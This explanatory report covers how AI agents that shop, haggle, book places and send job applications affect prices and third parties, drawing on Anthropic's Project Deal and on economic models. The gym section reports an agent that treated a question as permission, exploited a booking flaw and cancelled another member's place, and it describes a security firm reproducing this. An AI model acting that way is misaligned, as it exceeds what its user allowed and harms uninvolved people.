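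Guo and colleagues found that the assistant can raise both of the platform's prices when the platform offers the high- and middle-quality products, but lowers both when it offers the high- and low-quality ones. Some users end up worse off even when both prices fall. Suppose a shopper used to pay £20 for the best product, which is worth £50 to her. It now costs £18, but the assistant also shows her a middle-quality product, worth £40 to her, for £12. The lower price catches her attention, so she buys the middle-quality product and gains £28 rather than the £30 she gained before.

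An agent that chooses for the shopper avoids this mistake but can raise prices. In the model, shoppers without AI give too little weight to differences in quality, which limits what the better sellers can charge. An agent gives quality its full weight, so those sellers can charge more.

These results are all theoretical. Every shopper in the model has the same AI tool, so the model does not directly show what happens to people without one. They would presumably pay the same higher prices but would not hear about the third product.

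### Looking for the effect in real shops

No field study appears to have measured how shopping agents change the prices other people pay. Guo and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants increased consumer spending and AI-enhanced search led to more purchases, but those findings concern the people who used the tools. Hadfield and Koh call for more work on how distortions in agents' choices affect prices.

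Agents have so far bought too little for an effect to show up in overall prices. At their Black Friday share of one order in 6,150, the average of £8.11 in the two-shop example would fall by only about 0.15p, even if none of their users would otherwise have compared prices. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect on products for which agents already place a large share of orders. They could compare prices before and after the agents arrived, as Assad and colleagues did with pricing software at German petrol stations. They would also need to record separately the prices that shops show to agents and to people, because an average of the two could fall while people without agents paid more.

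## Claude agents haggling for Anthropic staff

Unlike most goods in shops, second-hand goods seldom have a firm price, so an agent that buys or sells them has to haggle, often with another agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's Claude models haggled over its employees' belongings. People with the stronger model got better prices at the expense of the people they traded with. If everyone responds by paying for a stronger agent, the advantages could cancel out, and people would have paid for the agents without getting better prices.

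### Four markets for the same belongings

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market counted only after they answered a survey. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then handed over the goods, and one employee received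 a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large gaps in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it, but $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

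Participants got their models at random, so keener negotiators were no more likely to have Opus. But the price estimates cover only completed deals, and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates overstate the effect.

### Did people notice a weaker agent?

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off.

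The survey was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, a standard statistical test would have detected a preference for Opus only if at least 20 had ranked it higher. The stakes were also low. The average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases in the real market, so the price gaps add up to only about $14 per person.

However, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary seller would see only the price her own agent got, so she would be even less likely to notice that another agent could have got more.

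### A book exchange between six offices

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After chatting with its user for about five minutes, each Claude agent went onto an open trading floor to find a book the user would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

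An agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books. For ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and found that the agents traded well given what they knew. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users.

This kind of error can harm third parties. If an agent takes a novel that its user will never read, someone who would have loved it goes without, and nobody gains. A longer interview could therefore help strangers as well as the user, whereas better haggling mostly helps the user at someone else's expense.

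The researchers also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These re-runs were simulations, though they were based on real people's preferences.

### Paying for a stronger agent

The extra $2.68 that an Opus seller gets is a transfer from the buyer. The buyer agreed to the deal but had no say in the seller's choice of agent, so a seller who upgrades can ignore the buyer's loss.

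Suppose everyone in the office market starts with Haiku, and Opus costs an extra $10. The first person to upgrade gains about $14 from better prices, which leaves her $4 better off, while the people she trades with lose a total of $14. Everyone else has the same reason to upgrade. If the measured effects are additive, prices will be only 23 cents higher once everyone has Opus, because the sellers' and buyers' advantages nearly cancel. Each person will then have paid $10 for almost no improvement in prices.

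Most of the $10 could be profit for the AI company rather than waste. Only the extra computing uses up resources, and competition between AI companies might push the fee down towards that cost. The company still has an interest in the race, since it can sell upgrades to both sides. *Game Manipulators* (2023) notes that research on delegation had not explored how much delegates can profit from the contracts people offer them.

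The two extra deals per Opus user could be a real benefit if they would not otherwise have happened, or they could be deals that Opus agents took from others. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the three that did not count averaged 199, compared with 186 in the real all-Opus market. Two of those three included Haiku agents. This rough comparison gives no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals.

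### Sending a tougher negotiator

An agent can also get better terms by being less willing to concede. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who published "An Essay on Bargaining" in 1956. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $40. If the buyer sends a friend who can't spend more than $45, and the seller knows this, the seller does best to accept $45. The buyer gains by giving up the power to offer more. The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the limit or thinks the friend can phone for permission to exceed it.

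Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the same reasoning to firms whose owners decide how to pay their managers. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and its price is 100 minus the total number of units they make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each firm makes a profit of 400.

One owner then bases her manager's pay 70% on profit and 30% on revenue. The manager acts as if a unit cost only 28 and makes 28 units, and the rival cuts its output to 16. The first firm's profit rises to 448 and the rival's falls to 256. If both owners use this contract, each firm makes 24 units and earns only 288.

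The owners' race benefits customers, who pay 52 instead of 60. But Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, owners prefer less aggressive managers and customers pay more.

Hadfield and Koh call bargaining through AI agents a preference selection game. Each user first chooses what her agent will pursue and how readily it will settle, and then the agents bargain.

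### Splitting 60

Suppose two people can share 60 if their agents reach a deal, and each must first choose a moderate or a tough agent. The table shows what a user receives.

| User's agent | Against a moderate agent | Against a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30 | 20 |
| Tough | 40 | 0 |

If a share t of all agents is tough, a tough agent can expect 40(1 − t) and a moderate one 30(1 − t) + 20t, or 30 − 10t. The two are equal when t is one third. Nobody then gains by switching, which economists call a mixed equilibrium. One bargain in nine is between two tough agents and fails. Each side can expect 26.7, compared with 30 if everyone used a moderate agent.

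How much a tough agent harms others depends on how common tough agents already are. If everyone else is moderate, a user who switches to a tough agent gains 10 and her counterparty loses 10. If a third of agents are already tough, she gains nothing on average, but her counterparties lose an average of 20 per bargain.

Two people who bargain with each other regularly could avoid failed deals by settling into fixed roles, with one always tough and the other always moderate. Strangers have no obvious way to decide who takes which role.

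The total loss depends on how much a tough agent can take from a moderate one. If it takes an extra g, the equilibrium share of tough agents is g/30 and each side expects

30 − g²/30.

When g is 20 instead of 10, two thirds of agents are tough, four in nine bargains fail, and each side expects only 16.7. When g is 0, toughness wins nothing extra, so nobody has a reason to choose it.

### Aggressive instructions made little difference

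Project Deal allows a rough test of this theory, because some participants asked for tough agents. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while others wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

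Taken at face value, these results put g close to zero, so there would be no race to choose tougher agents. But the estimate for aggressive buyers has a margin of error of about $4, so they could still have saved $3 per item, which is more than buyers saved by having Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

The instructions also lacked what made the friend with $45 effective. An agent told to negotiate hard could still concede, and the other side didn't know its instructions. A firm limit that the other agent can verify might have a much larger effect than telling an agent to negotiate aggressively.

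An agent that never concedes may do badly. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested negotiating agents on simulated refunds, bills and private sales. In 97% of scenarios, the other side walked away from a simple program that never conceded. This result depends on the simulation's rules, which ended the talks after repeated demands that the other side could not accept.

The same simulation suggests that agents can also differ in how well they keep their user's limit secret. The 17 language models Liu tested revealed it in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. A careful program captured 70% of the available gain on average, but nothing when it added one sentence revealing the limit. Liu programmed the other side to exploit any such disclosure, which real language models often fail to do. Still, some of a stronger agent's advantage may come from keeping secrets, and a user could gain from that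 without any deal failing.

### Patience in supply-chain bargaining

Numerical instructions had a much larger effect in a simulation of firms buying from suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba for *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer that knew more about demand than the seller bargained with it over a quantity and a payment. The researchers told both agents how patient each side was. These patience figures explained 90% of the variation in the buyer-seller split that the experiment's settings produced.

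Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining shows why patience is valuable. Two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses some of its value with each round of waiting. Let δ₁ be the fraction of the value that the first side keeps after one round, and δ₂ the fraction that the second side keeps. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so the side that makes the first offer receives

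(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the total. With 60 to share and both fractions at 0.8, the first side gets 33. If its user sets the agent to act as if δ₁ were 0.95, it gets 50. If the other user does the same, the first side's share falls back to 31.

In Rubinstein's model the two sides agree immediately, so choosing more patient agents wastes nothing. The language models took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark for this market. Liang and Xu calculate that the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the maximum gain from trade. They treat this as a stress test, not a measure of the actual loss from waiting. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, so the delay would hardly matter in the sale of a used bicycle. It could matter more if people had to approve each offer or if the seller couldn't talk to anyone else in the meantime.

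The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, so about one in 90 failed, compared with one in nine in the example of splitting 60. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which language models run an online business, 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with suppliers failed, or about 0.6%. That count excludes the 10.9% of negotiations that the models started and never returned to, which would waste a real supplier's time.

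Today's models may reach agreement so often because they are accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. People made concessions out of fairness, while programs that calculated their best offer from probabilities pushed hard and often rejected deals. A developer or a determined user could make language models less accommodating, so their current behaviour is a weak guide to how they would bargain in a market where many people want an advantage.

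Other evidence suggests that users' instructions can matter more than they did in Project Deal. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and co-authors in which differences between the people writing the instructions carried over into the results and grew larger. They also cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations in which prompting strategy was found to be one of the main influences on results. Skilled instructions may therefore improve results even if asking an agent to be aggressive does not.

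### When a better model creates value

Paying for a stronger model can increase the total gain from a deal, not just one side's share of it. In the supply-chain simulation, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible gain from trade before counting delay, and the strongest group achieved 98.9%. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

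But a more capable model did not always win a larger share. When two copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When the strongest Qwen model sold to other companies' models, it kept only 27% of the gain. Liang and Xu argue that these results qualify the lesson of Project Deal, which compared models from a single company. A user might get a better price by switching to another company's model than by paying for a more capable one, and most of that benefit would come from the other side.

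### Limiting the race

A marketplace could give every user the same model, so that nobody could gain an advantage by paying for a better one. The split might still be unequal, since buyers and sellers fared differently even when they used the same model. A shared model would also concentrate power in its supplier, which might learn both sides' limits.

A corrective fee would be harder to apply. In the example of splitting 60, a fee of slightly more than 10 per bargain on tough agents would keep everyone moderate. But a marketplace can't easily distinguish a tough agent from one whose user values a bicycle highly. Limiting the number of offers would be simpler and reduce delay, though some deals might then fail because the agents reached the limit before agreeing.

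Another approach reduces the harm when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that renegotiate when their original strategies would produce a poor result for both. The new result must leave each side at least as well off as the original one. If two tough agents received 10 each instead of nothing, everyone would do at least as well as before, as long as people kept choosing the same agents.

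People would probably choose tough agents more often, because toughness would be less risky. In the new equilibrium, half of all agents would be tough and each side would expect 25, down from 26.7. Softening the penalty for failure can therefore make everyone worse off unless something else discourages toughness.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) addresses bargaining that involves threats. A person gives her agent an extra goal, such as keeping a worthless digital token, and makes it respond to threats against the token exactly as it would to threats of real harm. The other side could then threaten the token instead, and if bargaining failed, only the token would be lost. The other side keeps its bargaining power, but it must believe that the agent will respond this way.

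Developers could also teach agents how hard to push. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But if only one company restrains its agents, its users may get worse deals. In the example of splitting 60, a moderate agent gets only 20 from a tough one, so people might switch to a company whose agents take 40. A marketplace could prevent this by applying the same standard to every agent that trades there.

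## A gym waiting list in Melbourne and the design of booking systems

When an agent books a scarce place, the person who misses out has not agreed to the outcome, unlike in a haggle, where both sides agree to the final price. In the best-known example of 2026, an agent cancelled another member's place at an Australian gym. That case is unusual, since most booking agents break no rules and get places simply because they are faster than people. The evidence on the gym case is one incident and a security company's attempt to reproduce it, while the evidence on speed comes from a newspaper's test, an economic model and a laboratory experiment.

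### From fourth place to third

On 10 August 2026, ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a Melbourne man who found booking his morning gym classes a chore had given the job to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use websites, calendars and payment services. The agent found a way to book classes months ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up.

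The agent replied that it had tested this on the person at the top of the list, and "it actually went through". The man was now third. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he asked the agent to undo the removal and it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back." According to Men's Fitness, the other member would have had to rejoin at the back. The man then had his agent email the booking software company to warn it of the weakness.

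Removing the person at the top of the waiting list did the user little good. If one place in the class had come free, it would have gone to the person who was originally second. The user would have gained only if exactly three places had come free, because with fewer he would still have missed out and with more he would have got in anyway. The person removed could have lost a class if even one place had come free. The user had also only asked whether the agent could move him up, and it treated the question as permission to try.

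The next day, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), published a note linking the episode to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent. The agency advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly where these could affect other users. If the agent had needed the man's approval before each cancellation, the other member would probably have kept their place, because the man was alarmed when he found out.

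The story is open to doubt. The man works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age found considerable public scepticism for that reason. He later deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to give the BBC an interview. ABC did not name the gym or the software company, so outsiders can't easily check his account. The event was also months old by August, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates it to 30 April.

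### Ten attempts to reproduce it

The security company Aikido tested whether an agent would behave this way. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Aikido's researchers built an imitation gym website with the weaknesses the man described. They connected it to OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, the model named in the AI Incident Database, and held ten conversations with the agent.

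In nine of the ten runs, the agent booked further ahead than the website allowed, and in five of those it did so after the user's first message. In two runs, it cancelled another member's reservation. The members were fictional, and the researchers never told the agent to exploit a weakness.

This makes the Melbourne story more believable, though it can't prove it happened. It is also weak evidence of how often agents do such things. With two cancellations in ten runs, the true rate for this set-up could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one website, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and its researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top companies usually reject such behaviour.

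The weakness in the booking software existed before the agent found it. A person with the right skills could also have used it, though few gym members would have looked for it themselves. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) describes it as a gap that many small businesses share. Ordinary security work can close such gaps, and the case for doing it is uncontroversial. A later section takes up the harder liability question of who should compensate the other member.

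### When the fastest agent wins

Suppose the software is secure and the agent follows every rule. Places go on sale at seven in the morning, and the agent books one before any person has finished typing. *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026) reports that *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, tried using AI to wait for high-demand bookings in 2026 and found it remarkably easy to get one as soon as it became available.

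This was a demonstration and doesn't show how many people use agents this way. Keiwan Wind, an information systems researcher whom Isaacs interviewed, says there is no good evidence on how common agents are in bookings for campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps. In Wind's view, automating a booking once took considerable programming expertise, but people can now increasingly describe the task to an AI system instead.

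In a simple example, twenty people want five places in a class, and each values a place at £20. If all of them are equally quick, each has a 25% chance, worth £5. Then five of them get agents, which book faster than the other fifteen people can, so the five get every place. They gain £15 each and the other fifteen lose £5 each. The gains and losses both total £75, so no value has been lost yet.

The loss comes when the others get agents too. If nineteen people have agents, the twentieth has no chance without one and a 25% chance with one, so she would pay up to £5 for it. Each person does better with an agent at any price below £5, whatever the rest do. Once all twenty have one, each person's chance is back at 25%. At a price of £4, together they have spent £80 to compete for places worth £100 in total. Wind expects this kind of loop, in which an advantage gradually becomes a requirement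 for taking part.

Agents can also make booking fairer for some people. Wind points out that first-come-first-served systems already favour those with fast internet and flexible schedules. A nurse on shift at seven could use an agent to compete with people who are free at that hour. But waking early to book showed that someone really wanted the class, which a booking made by an agent doesn't show.

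Agents also make distance matter less, because they can watch for cheap campsites anywhere. Wind worries that wealthier outsiders will compete with local residents for places whose prices partly reflect local incomes. Reserving some places for residents would limit this competition without excluding visitors.

Blocking agents is a weak solution. Wind expects agents to vary their timing and spread bookings over several accounts so that they look like many separate people. Even if a booking system detected every agent, it would not distinguish one that helps a person through a confusing website from one that buys in bulk for a reseller. Blocking agents would also still leave the fastest typists with an advantage.

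### How scalpers sell free appointments

Economists studied the effects of booking speed before personal agents existed, because scalpers were already using software to book free appointments and sell them. German consular appointments in Beirut, where many Syrian refugees were seeking visas, disappeared almost as soon as they became available, yet many of the people booked never turned up. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, report prices of up to $500 for German consular appointments in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. In China, scalpers sold appointments at prestigious hospitals for up to 50 times the official price.

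An identity check at the appointment did not stop scalpers. They booked under invented names, found a customer, cancelled, and immediately rebooked in the customer's name. They could do this safely because nobody else was quick enough to take the cancelled slot.

Hakimov and colleagues modeled this market. In their model, a scalper decides whether to pay a fixed cost to operate and then announces a price. Each person who wants an appointment either pays him or applies directly. Under first come, first served, the scalper books every slot before anyone else can, so people who apply directly get nothing. Anyone who values a slot at more than his price therefore buys from him.

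In their main example, five people want four slots, and their valuations range evenly from 50 to 100 points. Operating costs the scalper 150 points. At a price of 60, each person has an 80% chance of being willing to pay. The average number willing to pay is four, but about 33% of the time all five are, and the scalper has only four slots to sell. He therefore sells 3.67 on average and makes a profit of

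60 × 3.67 − 150 ≈ 70 points.

No other price on the researchers' list earns him more. Buyers value a slot at 80 points on average and pay 60, but not everyone buys, so each of the five people who want appointments can expect to gain only about 15 points. If the authority drew lots instead, each would have an 80% chance of a free slot worth 75 points on average, an expected gain of 60.

One advantage of scalping is that slots go to people who value them at 80 points on average, compared with 75 under a lottery. But some slots stay empty when too few people will pay, so the slots that people use are worth about 294 points in total, compared with 300 under a lottery. The scalper's costs use up another 150 points.

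Cheaper software makes the problem worse. If only three people want the four slots, the scalper can still book all four and charge each person 50 points. The 150 points he takes in just cover his costs. If an agent reduced those costs to 30, he would earn 120 points by creating a shortage.

### Batch allocation

Hakimov and colleagues propose batch allocation, in which a booking system collects applications for a fixed period, such as a day, and then allocates the slots together. If there are enough slots, every applicant gets one. Otherwise, the system assigns them by lottery. A cancelled slot goes into the next batch, so a scalper can't cancel a booking and immediately rebook the slot for a customer.

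An application made in the first second now has the same chance as one made in the last hour. The scalper can enter a customer's name in the lottery, but the customer can enter it herself for free and have the same chance. He could still fill the lottery with invented names, but he could not transfer any slots they won.

He could, however, threaten to submit millions of applications under invented names if nobody buys from him, which would cut everyone else's chance to almost zero. One person might then pay him not to do it, which would help the others too. Hakimov and colleagues show in the appendix to the published paper that, when demand exceeds supply, he can earn at most 55% of the highest possible valuation this way. That is 55 points in the example, far less than his costs of 150. A scalper whose software costs almost nothing to run might still find the threat worthwhile. A small fee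 for each application would make the threat too expensive to carry out, and checking each name when it enters the lottery would prevent it.

The researchers tested both systems with 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin. Each group had one scalper and five people who wanted appointments, though only three of the five took part in some rounds. Every round had four slots. Each group played 40 rounds, switching between the two systems every ten rounds. Participants played for real money and earned €14.73 on average. The table covers the last five rounds under each condition, when everyone had experienced both systems.

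| Booking system | People wanting four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | about −20 |
| Batch allocation | 5 | 20.5% | −23 |
| Batch allocation | 3 | 7.5% | −10 |

When five people wanted slots, scalpers took time to learn that batch allocation left them nothing to sell. Of the 40 scalpers, 29 entered in the first round under these conditions and only 6 in the last. Across all such rounds, scalpers entered 137 times and profited twice, by 15 points each time.

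Every group used first come, first served before batch allocation, so scalpers might have given up because they were tired of losing money. But they came back when first come, first served returned, so the booking rule is the more likely cause. Scalpers earned less than the predicted 70 points under first come, first served, because people often refused to buy even when the price was below their valuation. The researchers think they were trying to discourage high prices or further scalping. Real visa applicants with more to lose might be less willing to refuse.

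The experiment tested scalpers. Unlike them, a personal agent that books for its own user doesn't need invented names or resale, but it still takes the place from somebody slower when booking is first come, first served. Batch allocation removes the advantage of speed, leaving the agent only the advantage of reliably applying.

### One entry per person

In the example of twenty people and five places, a lottery restores everyone's 25% chance, but only if each person enters once. Suppose each of the five agents can enter ten times. Their users then hold 50 of the 65 entries, or 77%. Even if nobody can win more than one place, each agent's user has about a 69% chance and everyone else about 10%. The others would soon get agents that enter ten times too, and the booking system would have to process 200 entries to fill five places. Employers similarly receive too many applications when applying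 takes no effort.

The booking system therefore has to verify who each entry is for. A gym can do this easily, because it has a list of members and can check their cards at the door. Without the door check, a member could enter his friends' names and use whichever place won. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), a summary of the published paper, notes that batch allocation is unlikely to work for big concerts and sports events, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome. The method suits public offices and overbooked trains better. Restaurants fall in between, since few ask for identification but many have a customer's telephone number or payment card details.

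Lotteries also have drawbacks. People must wait for an answer, and somebody who barely wants the class has the same chance as somebody who has looked forward to it all week. With a 25% chance each week, 10% of people would miss out eight weeks in a row. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving each applicant one draw for each period she has waited, and Wind also favours giving weight to earlier failures. Agents could build up extra draws by applying every week for classes their users don't want, so applicants who decline a place should lose their extra draws.

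If applicants also care which slot they get, the system can ask them to rank the slots and use the lottery to decide the order in which they choose. The first person drawn gets her favourite, and each later person gets the best slot left on her list. Listing every acceptable time in one application also gives an agent less reason to enter several lotteries and cancel the extra places.

### Deposits and waiting lists

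Many businesses would rather ask for a deposit than run a lottery. If the business returns the deposit when the customer arrives, customers lose money only on bookings they don't use. This would discourage an agent from holding five tables for one dinner, because its user would lose four deposits. It does not reduce the advantage of faster agents, since a user whose agent takes the last table gets the deposit back by turning up.

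Deposits also only partly deter scalpers. They stop a scalper from creating an artificial shortage, because he would lose money by blocking slots that nobody had agreed to buy, but he can still profit when there are too few slots. In one example from Hakimov and colleagues' appendix, 20 people want 15 slots, which they value at 10 to 100. The deposit is 2, and the scalper loses it each time he transfers a slot to a customer.

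The scalper still enters, and charges 28. Someone who values a slot at 36 would have a 21% chance of getting one if she applied directly, which is worth 7.6 to her. Through the scalper, her chance is 97%, which is worth 0.97 × (36 − 28) = 7.8, so she pays him. A much larger deposit might drive him out, but it would also deter people who can't spare the money.

Waiting lists stop scalpers from swapping names, because a cancelled place goes to the next person on the list. But they encourage people to join before they need a place. The wait for a rental flat in Stockholm has reached 20 years, and parents add their newborn children to the queue. An agent could add its user to every such list in a city, and each addition would make that list a worse guide to who needs a place now.

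### Laws on ticket bots and resold reservations

In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids people to get around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of a queue. It also forbids people to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the breach, or knew or should have known about it. The act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to gym classes, campsites or restaurant tables.

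The act does not ban software from buying tickets, despite its name. A personal agent that waits in the online queue and buys two tickets within the limit probably complies, however fast it is. An agent that gets past a test meant to keep software out of the queue could break the law, even if its user wants only one ticket and never resells it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took more than four years to bring its first cases. In January 2021 it settled with three New York ticket brokers, which it accused of using software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

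In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around ticket limits and buy more than 379,000 tickets in just over a year. This is like entering a lottery under many names. A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. Ticketmaster also earns fees when brokers resell tickets on its site, so it may have little reason to enforce them.

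New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, bars online services from listing, advertising or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The state can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, which can accrue daily for each restaurant. No case under the act has become as prominent as the FTC's. The act would probably block an unauthorised marketplace where one diner's agent buys a table from another's, but it doesn't stop an agent from booking five tables for its own user and cancelling four at the last minute.

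## Job applications written and sent by agents

An employer can't choose applicants by lottery, as a gym can with members, because it cares much more about whom it gets. Somebody therefore has to read the applications. If agents make applying take almost no effort, employers will have more to read, and a careful application will also no longer show that the applicant is interested or able.

Field data from a large freelance marketplace are good evidence on the second harm, but the evidence on volume is weaker. Most of the research covers tools that write a letter for a person to send, so it provides little evidence about agents that also find the jobs and apply unprompted.

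### Ten times the reading for the same jobs

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends 10 applications. If employers take a minute to read each application, they spend about 167 hours reading. If agents raise the number of applications to 100 per person, everyone applies for every job and the reading takes about 1,667 hours. Employers still fill the same 100 jobs, and an applicant's average chance of getting one remains 10%.

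No applicant has a reason to send fewer applications. If employers choose at random and only one person switches to 100 applications, her chance of at least one offer rises from about 10% to 63%. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so her gain lowers other applicants' chances. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use job applications to show how using an agent can make sense for each person and still leave the market working badly. They argue that a very large number of applications raises the cost of screening and makes it harder to pick the right candidate.

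This argument is theoretical, and theory alone doesn't settle whether people apply too much. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, point out that applicants also ignore the employer's benefit from a good match, which could lead them to apply too little.

Employers can also leave more applications unread. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job attracted 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Using records of employers' clicks, the paper estimates that employers considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after, so they ignored a larger share of applicants. AI probably explains only part of the increase in applications, because the number of people applying grew by 46% while applications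 per person grew by 23%.

Figures from other sources are rougher. LinkedIn's chief executive says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites an earlier LinkedIn figure, a 45% rise in a single year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless one counts applications per person and the other counts the total. Neither separates the effect of AI from that of a weak job market.

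Employers may also fill jobs more slowly. In the model in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026), easier applications make it worthwhile for a firm to wait for a better candidate. The average unemployed American had been looking for 3.2 months in the 1990s and 5.3 months in the late 2010s. The increase was larger in sectors with more online job search, though those sectors may have differed in other ways. In the model, AI speeds up the trend, although less informative applications offset about half of the effect of easier applying. People whom employers repeatedly screen out suffer most.

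### What a careful letter used to show

Suppose applicants value serious consideration by an employer at £15. An able applicant can write a careful letter in 20 minutes, while a less able one needs an hour to work out what the job involves. If their time is worth £20 an hour, the letter costs the able applicant £6.67 and the less able one £20, so only the able applicant writes one. The careful letter is then what economists call a costly signal, from which the employer can infer ability even if the letter contains no other useful information.

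Once an agent can write a careful cover letter for pennies, every applicant sends one. If half the applicants are capable, an employer who reads a careful letter can infer only that its sender has an even chance of being capable. Letters also lose their value as evidence of interest. When applicants wrote their own letters, someone with one free evening could write to only a few employers, so each of them knew it was among her favourites.

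To measure care, Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each letter from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double:

score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks).

Letters could score up to 18 points, and a near-copy of another letter by the same worker earned no points for tailoring. Because each applicant also named a price, the researchers could estimate how much a point was worth to employers in dollars. Before ChatGPT, one extra point improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $9. By 2024, it had the same effect as a cut of about $3.

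| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a one-standard-deviation better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $28 | $46 |

Employers at first had good reason to value the letters, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote higher-scoring letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only a minute and a half, so even a small saving of effort could disrupt the system. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a letter with one click. Letters from the tool scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Letter scores no longer predicted who would do the job well.

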